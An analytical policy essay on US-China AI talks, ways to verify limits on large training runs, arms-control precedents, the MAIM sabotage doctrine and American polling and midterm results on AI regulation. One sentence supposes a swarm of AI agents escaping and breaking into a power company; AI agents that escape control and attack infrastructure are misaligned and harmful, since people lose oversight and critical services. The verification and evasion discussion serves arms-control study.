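Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues expected little agreement (*AI Safety*, 2026). Gewirtz and Sheehan thought neither country was ready to slow down, but that the two countries still had plenty to discuss (*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, 2026). Campbell saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026).

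Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman calling it the first such dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. Diplomats from both governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

After the summit, both governments committed in writing to hold a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these commitments alongside others, such as tariff cuts. The American wording, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, is nearly identical, except that it uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese list uses "AI". The White House said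 the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence". The discrepancy is trivial, but it is a reason to check one government's account of what the other accepted.

Neither commitment would slow AI development. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack, and a quick call could correct that. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

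Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. They had disagreed in the same way at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it.

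Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the largest claim a day later. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's official account doesn't mention a military agreement. In the version published as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi says the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control", and Trump asks for more cooperation on "super intelligence". The claim of a military agreement comes from Bessent's remarks to CNBC, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points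 out that neither side has explained how it would work.

In Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions but is much easier to deny. Both agreements are about how armies use AI, so a lab could obey them fully while training models as fast as it liked.

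Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xi still met Trump, which counts against the fear that chip controls make talks impossible, although nobody knows what he might have offered without the controls. AsiaOne reports that the two were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

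### Checking a limit on training

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's law and Josh Hawley's bill. An Nvidia H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers usually get perhaps 40 percent of that in training. Reaching the threshold in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as some 32,000 homes. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would take eight years to reach the threshold.

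A violation on this scale would leave traces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ways to look for them. The methods differ in how much permission they need, from none for satellites to a great deal for monitoring inside the chips.

| Method | What it would catch | What it would miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Large undeclared purchases | Smuggled chips, chips sold before the count began, secret factories | Sales records exist for American chips, but not for Huawei's |
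| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | What the chips are doing, and small or disguised sites | In use now |
| Energy monitoring | Sites that draw tens of megawatts | Whether a site is training models or serving users | Simple with utility data, which China would have to share |
| Inspections | Forbidden training at declared sites | Sites that nobody declared | Nuclear inspectors offer a model, but rivals have never tried it on AI |
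| Reporting built into chips | Large training runs, and chips that have moved | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with | Location checks are close, but secure records of training are not |

Chip counts are least reliable for chips made in China, which are the most important ones to count. The Commerce Department considered 200,000 AI chips to be Huawei's limit for 2025. If Huawei made 600,000, each half as fast as an H200, the 400,000 uncounted chips could carry out about seven threshold-sized runs at once.

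Satellites would find most buildings large enough to hold that many chips. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of big data centres from satellite images and building permits. But a data centre running a model for customers looks much like one training a new model, so verification would also require finding out what the chips are used for.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit explains how inspectors could check a developer's training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the data and steps it had used. Inspectors would then rerun a small part of the training and see whether they got the same result. To hide a run, a developer would have to invent a convincing account of what thousands of chips had been doing. The rerun could happen on a secure machine that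 both sides trusted, so that inspectors never took away a copy of the model.

Building such a machine is as much a political problem as a technical one. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in its H20 chip, though the company denied there were any. Those regulators are unlikely to welcome an American chip designed to report on its owner. Americans would have the same worry about a Chinese device inside OpenAI.

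Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identify six largely independent approaches to verification that could back each other up, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. But many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat. Whistleblowing would also work unevenly. Many employees of frontier labs publicly backed a slowdown in September, but a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would risk prison. Dodge and Hochberg have a point when they say American institutions make cheating harder in the United States than it is in China.

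Better algorithms would also make a limit on computing harder to enforce. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that once took 29,000 chips would need about 3,600 after two years, drawing only 5 megawatts. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make violations harder to detect. Counting chips would also not reveal that a researcher had found a better method.

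The more a country could gain by cheating, the more reliable inspections must be. In the earlier two-country game, if one country racing is enough to cause a catastrophe and the chance of one is 5 percent, cheating undetected has an expected value of 4.5. The expected value is −5 if inspectors catch the cheating early and both sides go back to racing, and −0.5 if the country keeps the agreement. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once inspectors have about a 53 percent chance of catching it in time. If racing alone is worth 50 instead of 10, they need a chance of just over 90 percent.

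Existing methods might plausibly reach the first figure for very large training runs, but they are unlikely to reach the second. So people who think AI will decide who rules the world have good reason to demand far stricter inspections than people who expect ordinary commercial gains.

### What the arms-control record teaches

Mike Watson of the Free Beacon credits American power, more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for the small number of nuclear states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

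The treaty's inspectors have a mixed record. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while they were visiting its declared sites, and they learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. They later gained wider access in countries that agreed to it. In 1992 they found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement would need a way to search undeclared sites, and the two governments would have to decide beforehand what happens when inspectors find something.

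Biological weapons are the hawks' best example. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but provided for no inspections. It then built a huge secret programme, much of it disguised as civilian medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

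America did not lose the Cold War because Nixon gave up germ weapons. His advisers thought they were slow and unpredictable, and he kept his nuclear arsenal, so he could easily do without them. Few people in Washington think America could easily do without frontier models. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet germ weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had stopped. To be believed, a lab that paused to encourage others, as Geoffrey Irving suggests, would have to let outsiders check that its chips had stopped training models.

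Going first worked much better in 1991. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that America would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from its surface ships, and he asked Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts. Together, the two sides may have withdrawn as many as 17,000 weapons, without a treaty.

Conditions were unusually good for reciprocal cuts. The Soviet Union was falling apart, both governments feared losing track of their warheads, and each kept thousands of long-range weapons. Nobody inspected the cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't completed all of them. The episode shows that a country can cut first and have its rival follow when both already consider the weapons a liability. A similar response from China on AI would require Beijing to fear its own frontier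 models as well as America's.

The INF Treaty of 1987, which Reagan signed after NATO had deployed its missiles, is the best precedent for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. For 13 years, inspectors from each side visited the other's bases, and some lived beside missile factories to check what left them. The inspections worked while they lasted. Russia later tested a forbidden missile, which American intelligence detected. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. It also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same class of missile.

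AI would be easier to police than missiles in some ways. Only a few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them. A hidden stock of chips goes out of date within a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia. A large training run also needs a steady supply of electricity for months.

The differences that make AI harder to police are more serious. Inspectors could count missiles and watch a crew cut them up, but a developer can copy a model onto a few drives. Businesses and hospitals also depend on the chips that a treaty would restrict, whereas missiles have no commercial use. Diplomats would also have much less time. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, and the United States left it five years after accusing Russia of breaking it. If America's lead is four to eight months, China could overtake it long before diplomats settled a dispute over the evidence.

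These cases favour a crude agreement on very large training runs, with on-site inspectors and a short deadline for responding to violations. They give little support to a promise without inspections, which is all Trump and Xi have discussed in public so far.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a way to restrain a rival without its consent. They argue that if one great power tried to build an AI that could dominate the others, the others would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already roughly describes the world.

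A threatened country would begin by spying on the rival's labs. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to spell out these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. They would also build data centres far from cities to limit deaths from an attack. If every government expected its attempt to build superintelligence to fail, none would have much reason to begin.

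The idea offers an unusual answer to the charge of unilateral disarmament. America could slow down without trusting China, provided it could detect and stop a Chinese attempt to race ahead. But American labs would face the same threat, and because they are ahead, they would probably be the first targets, which hawks would find hard to accept.

Critics doubt that governments would detect a rival's dash for superintelligence in time to stop it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. Nuclear deterrence avoids part of this problem, because a country can wait until missiles are in the air and still retaliate. But a country relying on sabotage has to strike before its rival succeeds, on whatever evidence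 it has.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND point to the danger of escalation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war between nuclear powers, so a rival may not believe a threat to do it. Cyberattacks are easier to threaten, but a lab with backups might lose only a few weeks of work. Supporters can reply that even a modest chance of sabotage would discourage investors and generals from betting everything on one huge project.

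Sabotage also conflicts with Amodei's plan for much stronger security at American labs. That security would leave Chinese intelligence knowing less about what the labs were building and more likely to assume the worst. Inspections could reassure Beijing without giving its spies the model, if engineers can build an inspection system that both governments trust.

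## What voters of each party want, and what the 2026 midterms showed

A slowdown lasting years, with or without China, would have to survive several American elections. Its supporters can take some encouragement from the polls, because majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast and want more regulation. But many Republicans hesitate when a pollster adds that China might get ahead, and there is little sign that AI decided many votes in November 2026.

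### How fast, and how many rules

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

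Americans were probably already worried about the pace of AI when Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, less than two weeks before the first interviews. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts that share at 63 percent in February, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Worry that AI is moving too fast seems to have grown during the year. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a rise in the share of adults who feel this way, based on Pew's mid-October survey of 5,273 adults. The Economist and YouGov put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 71 percent in May, according to *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026). Pollsters word their questions differently, so it is safer to compare Pew's surveys with each other than with those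 of other pollsters.

In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between February 17 and March 20. Sixty-five percent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent of all respondents said "too much". Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 percent wanted more regulation.

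The Republican majorities in these two surveys are so narrow that the true figure could be slightly under half. The answer "too little" is also vague, since a parent who wants chatbots kept away from children and an engineer who fears losing control of AI would both give it, though they want very different laws.

Republicans also like AI more than Democrats do. In a Fox News poll that Elkind reported in April, 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of it, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. That may explain part of the gap between the parties on pace and regulation, separately from any concerns about China.

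The parties agree much more about aims. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters with no named sponsor, asked people in mid-September whether they put safety or innovation first. Among Democrats, 80 percent chose safety, as did 73 percent of Republicans. The question was very easy to answer because it didn't mention what anyone would have to give up for safety.

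Naming a politician widens the gap between the parties. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump beat in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than he has. Seventy-three percent of Democrats said yes, compared with 8 percent of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey, but more than twice the gap on whether the government has done too little.

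### Adding China to the question

Few Americans think their country is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Republicans were a little more confident in the United States than Democrats were, but more of them still chose China (30 percent) than the United States (17 percent).

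The public evidence suggests that America was ahead of China by several months. Voters' mistaken belief that China was ahead matters because many pollsters ask whether people would accept stricter rules if it meant losing the lead. Voters who think China already leads aren't being asked to give up anything.

Pew also asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Among Republicans, 54 percent said it was extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The age gap was wider, with 56 percent of people over 64 and 26 percent of those under 30 saying so.

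Three pollsters asked people to choose between caution and staying ahead. They got quite different results, apparently because they described the choice differently.

In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development that would manage potential risks to the country and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). A majority of every group did, though Republicans and older voters were more likely than others to choose speed. But the question gave a benefit of the careful approach and no drawback, so a voter could easily choose it while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway.

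In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if that might hand the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did. Republicans were clearly less keen than Democrats, but more of them supported stricter rules than opposed them. In the company's survey a year earlier, most voters had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, and both views together are close to Amodei's position.

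Politico's *Poll* found less support in May 2026 among Trump voters, whom it divided into those who identify with his MAGA movement and those who don't. In the non-MAGA group, 54 percent put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China developed faster. MAGA voters split evenly, 42 percent to 42, between that and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China.

In the same poll, about three-quarters of Trump voters wanted the government either to regulate AI strictly or to set broad principles for it. Many who favoured some government role therefore didn't choose safety when it might help China. The comparison is rough, because "broad principles" can mean very light regulation.

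By September, Politico was polling people about slowing AI down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes its finding that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to care about staying ahead.

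Those answers can be consistent. A person can fear extinction and still think an American slowdown wouldn't prevent it, because China could build the dangerous system instead. Others may have meant that extinction was possible but very unlikely. The contrast with April also suggests that people are more comfortable with stricter rules than with slowing down, although different pollsters produced the two results five months apart.

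The questions with exact figures for both parties show how much depends on the subject. All these polls date from 2026.

| What people said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety comes before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September, reported by Labow | 76% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March | 77% | 53% |
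| It is extremely or very important that America lead in AI | Pew Research Center, June | 34% | 54% |

The parties differ by more than 20 points on the pace and regulation of AI even when China isn't mentioned, so China isn't the only thing that divides them. But Republicans give more weight to the rivalry with China, so a candidate who wants their votes for a slowdown has to explain what would happen to the American lead.

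Some voters reject the comparison with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the AP she didn't see why America couldn't be "more humane about it" instead of copying whatever China does (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, shared some of the common worries about AI but said the speed of its development "doesn't really bother me".

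### Would Republicans accept a deal?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 77 percent of Republican voters supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, 47 percent strongly and 30 percent somewhat, while 9 percent were opposed. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for the poll between May 8 and 10, 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which commissioned the poll, is an advocacy group that opposes weakening state AI laws.

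The poll's wording made it easy to agree. Morning Consult asked respondents to picture Trump sitting across the table from the Chinese and able to "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". In this scenario, terrorists would not be able to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, AI would never control nuclear weapons, and "America, not China", would set the global standard.

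America gives up nothing in that agreement, and no American lab would have to slow down training its next model. Mike Watson of the Free Beacon dismisses an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he could probably support this agreement. Naming Trump as the negotiator would also help with Republicans, if people take cues from their party's leaders as the students in Geoffrey Cohen's welfare experiment did.

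The result still shows that few Republican voters object in principle to negotiating with Beijing about AI, but it can't show that they would accept a mutual slowdown, in which Chinese inspectors might visit American data centres.

The wording of several of the group's other questions favors the same side. One attributed a call for safeguards to Trump before asking whether people agreed, and 89 percent did. Another asked people to choose between having the government review risky AI as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, requiring government approval before release, and "neither". With those options, it is not surprising that 91 percent chose some form of government review.

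A better question included a real alternative. When asked how to oversee advanced AI, 71 percent of these Republicans wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12 percent wanted no testing standards. An advocacy group chose this question too, but supporters of voluntary testing could find their own view among the answers.

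### Republican voters and their leaders

Only 13 percent of Trump voters told Politico in May that the federal government should stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, said most Republican voters were "not buying this idea" that the best policy was to have no rules at all. He also thought Americans wanted something moderate and didn't "want to shut the whole thing down".

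Trump voters do differ from their leaders, but the 13 percent figure makes the gap look bigger than it is, because Trump has not kept the government out of AI completely. He signed an order on voluntary testing in June and an accord with the companies in September. The accord can fairly be described as setting "broad principles for companies to work out", which was one of the options Trump voters could choose.

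The clearer disagreement is over whether testing should be mandatory. Most Republicans in the Morning Consult survey wanted the law to require it, whereas Trump and Mike Johnson have relied on voluntary promises. The survey also quoted two Trump advisers. David Sacks's line that "we've got to let the private sector cook" appealed to 12 percent, and Scott Bessent's promise to make sure "things stay safe" appealed to 71 percent. Few people would object to Bessent's promise, but the result suggests that Sacks's faction will find it harder to persuade Republican voters.

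Republican voters have noticed that Trump's priorities differ from theirs. In *Trump and AI*, 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, but only 28 percent thought Trump did. Even so, only 18 percent disapproved of his AI policy, while 40 percent approved and the rest weren't sure.

Other voters were harsher on Trump's handling of AI. AP-NORC found that 31 percent of all adults approved of it and 67 percent disapproved. Zapler (2026), in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, lists AI, the Iran war and tariffs among the issues on which Trump's positions were at odds with voters'.

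Trump voters are closer to Trump on the dispute over state laws. Politico found that 59 percent thought the federal government should set AI rules, while 24 percent preferred the states. Harris voters also favoured federal rules, by 51 percent to 27. But voters who want federal rules may not want to cancel state rules, especially before Congress has passed anything to replace them.

Democratic leaders have a different problem, because Democrats have become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Trump's return to office is the obvious explanation. A Democrat who wants strict rules may still be wary of the officials who would enforce them until January 2029, much as libertarians were after the ban on Fable 5.

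### Which party voters trusted on AI

Polls before the midterms differed on which party had the advantage on AI. In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, their only good news in the poll according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead on the issue by 42 to 29 percent. At about the same time, AP-NORC found a near tie, with 23 percent trusting Democrats more and 21 percent Republicans.

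AP-NORC's wording explains much of the difference from Quinnipiac's figures. AP-NORC let people answer that neither party could do a good job, and 39 percent did. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered it, so some voters with little faith in either party probably named the one they usually prefer. The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in the Quinnipiac poll nearly matched their 12-point lead in the race for the House, which fits that explanation.

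Quinnipiac also found that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. That figure doesn't show how many voters would cross party lines over the issue.

### The result and the money

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won the House and the Senate. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where the party hadn't won a Senate race since 1932. The new majority will take up the AI bills that members published after the election, but Trump can still veto them.

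AI companies and their investors had spent heavily to shape that Congress, mostly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one group backing Republicans and another backing Democrats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The other, Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards.

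Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future could claim that it had punished a legislator for regulating AI, which might frighten other legislators. But the winner didn't oppose regulation. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future and lost, so the race is poor evidence that either side's money can decide an election.

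In South Carolina's Senate race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. This was the most the industry spent on any competitive race in the general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Andrews clearly thought that data centres would hurt Graham, but Democrats also gained Senate seats in Iowa, Ohio and Texas that night, so a national swing alone could explain the result.

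Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Backing candidates who were going to win anyway can gain a group useful allies, but its win rate is then little evidence of its influence on voters. Leading the Future had started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Even Sam Altman, whose company's president helped fund the group, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

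### Did AI move votes?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That fits South Carolina, but Stan cites Fortune's count of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. The candidates' party seems to have mattered more than their position on AI. If voters had been rewarding support for safeguards, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's.

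Others explain the election with little reference to AI. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, thinks the Iran war and rising costs undermined Trump's agenda. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in campaigns. Franzen finds no single Democratic mandate on AI, as might be expected in a party that includes both George Whitesides, who rejects a ban, and supporters of Bernie Sanders's bills.

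The issue of rising costs overlaps with AI, because some people blame data centres for their electricity bills. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is the best evidence that an AI issue mobilised voters against the industry. Earlier in the year, Annenberg found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them.

Still, measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. A vote against a data center over its power and water use is also not a vote to slow frontier models, even if enough such votes would have that effect.

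Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Investors apparently expected the new Congress to be worse for the industry, which could be true even if no voter had been thinking about AI.

### How firm the opinions are

Many people say they aren't sure about AI when a poll gives them that option. In AP-NORC's poll, only about 2 percent gave no opinion on Trump's handling of the issue. *Trump and AI* offered "not sure" on a similar question less than two weeks earlier, and 29 percent chose it, including 42 percent of Republicans. Voters who are that uncertain may change their minds when a politician they trust takes a position.

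A majority of voters can also care about an issue without basing their votes on it. The nuclear freeze was very popular in 1982, yet Reagan, its best-known opponent, won 49 states in 1984. A senator who reads that 64 percent think AI is developing too fast has to guess how many of them would vote against her for disagreeing.

The polls are weakest on what people would give up for a slowdown. The pollsters didn't say whether "falling behind China" meant that a Chinese chatbot scores slightly better on a test or that the Chinese armed forces can break into American power stations. They also didn't mention lost savings or delayed medicines, which would make a slowdown less popular, or a serious accident caused by racing, which would probably make it more popular.

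None of these questions was about whether America should slow down if China did the same and inspectors could check, so voters' answers about slowing down and falling behind are a poor guide to what they would think of a mutual, verified slowdown.
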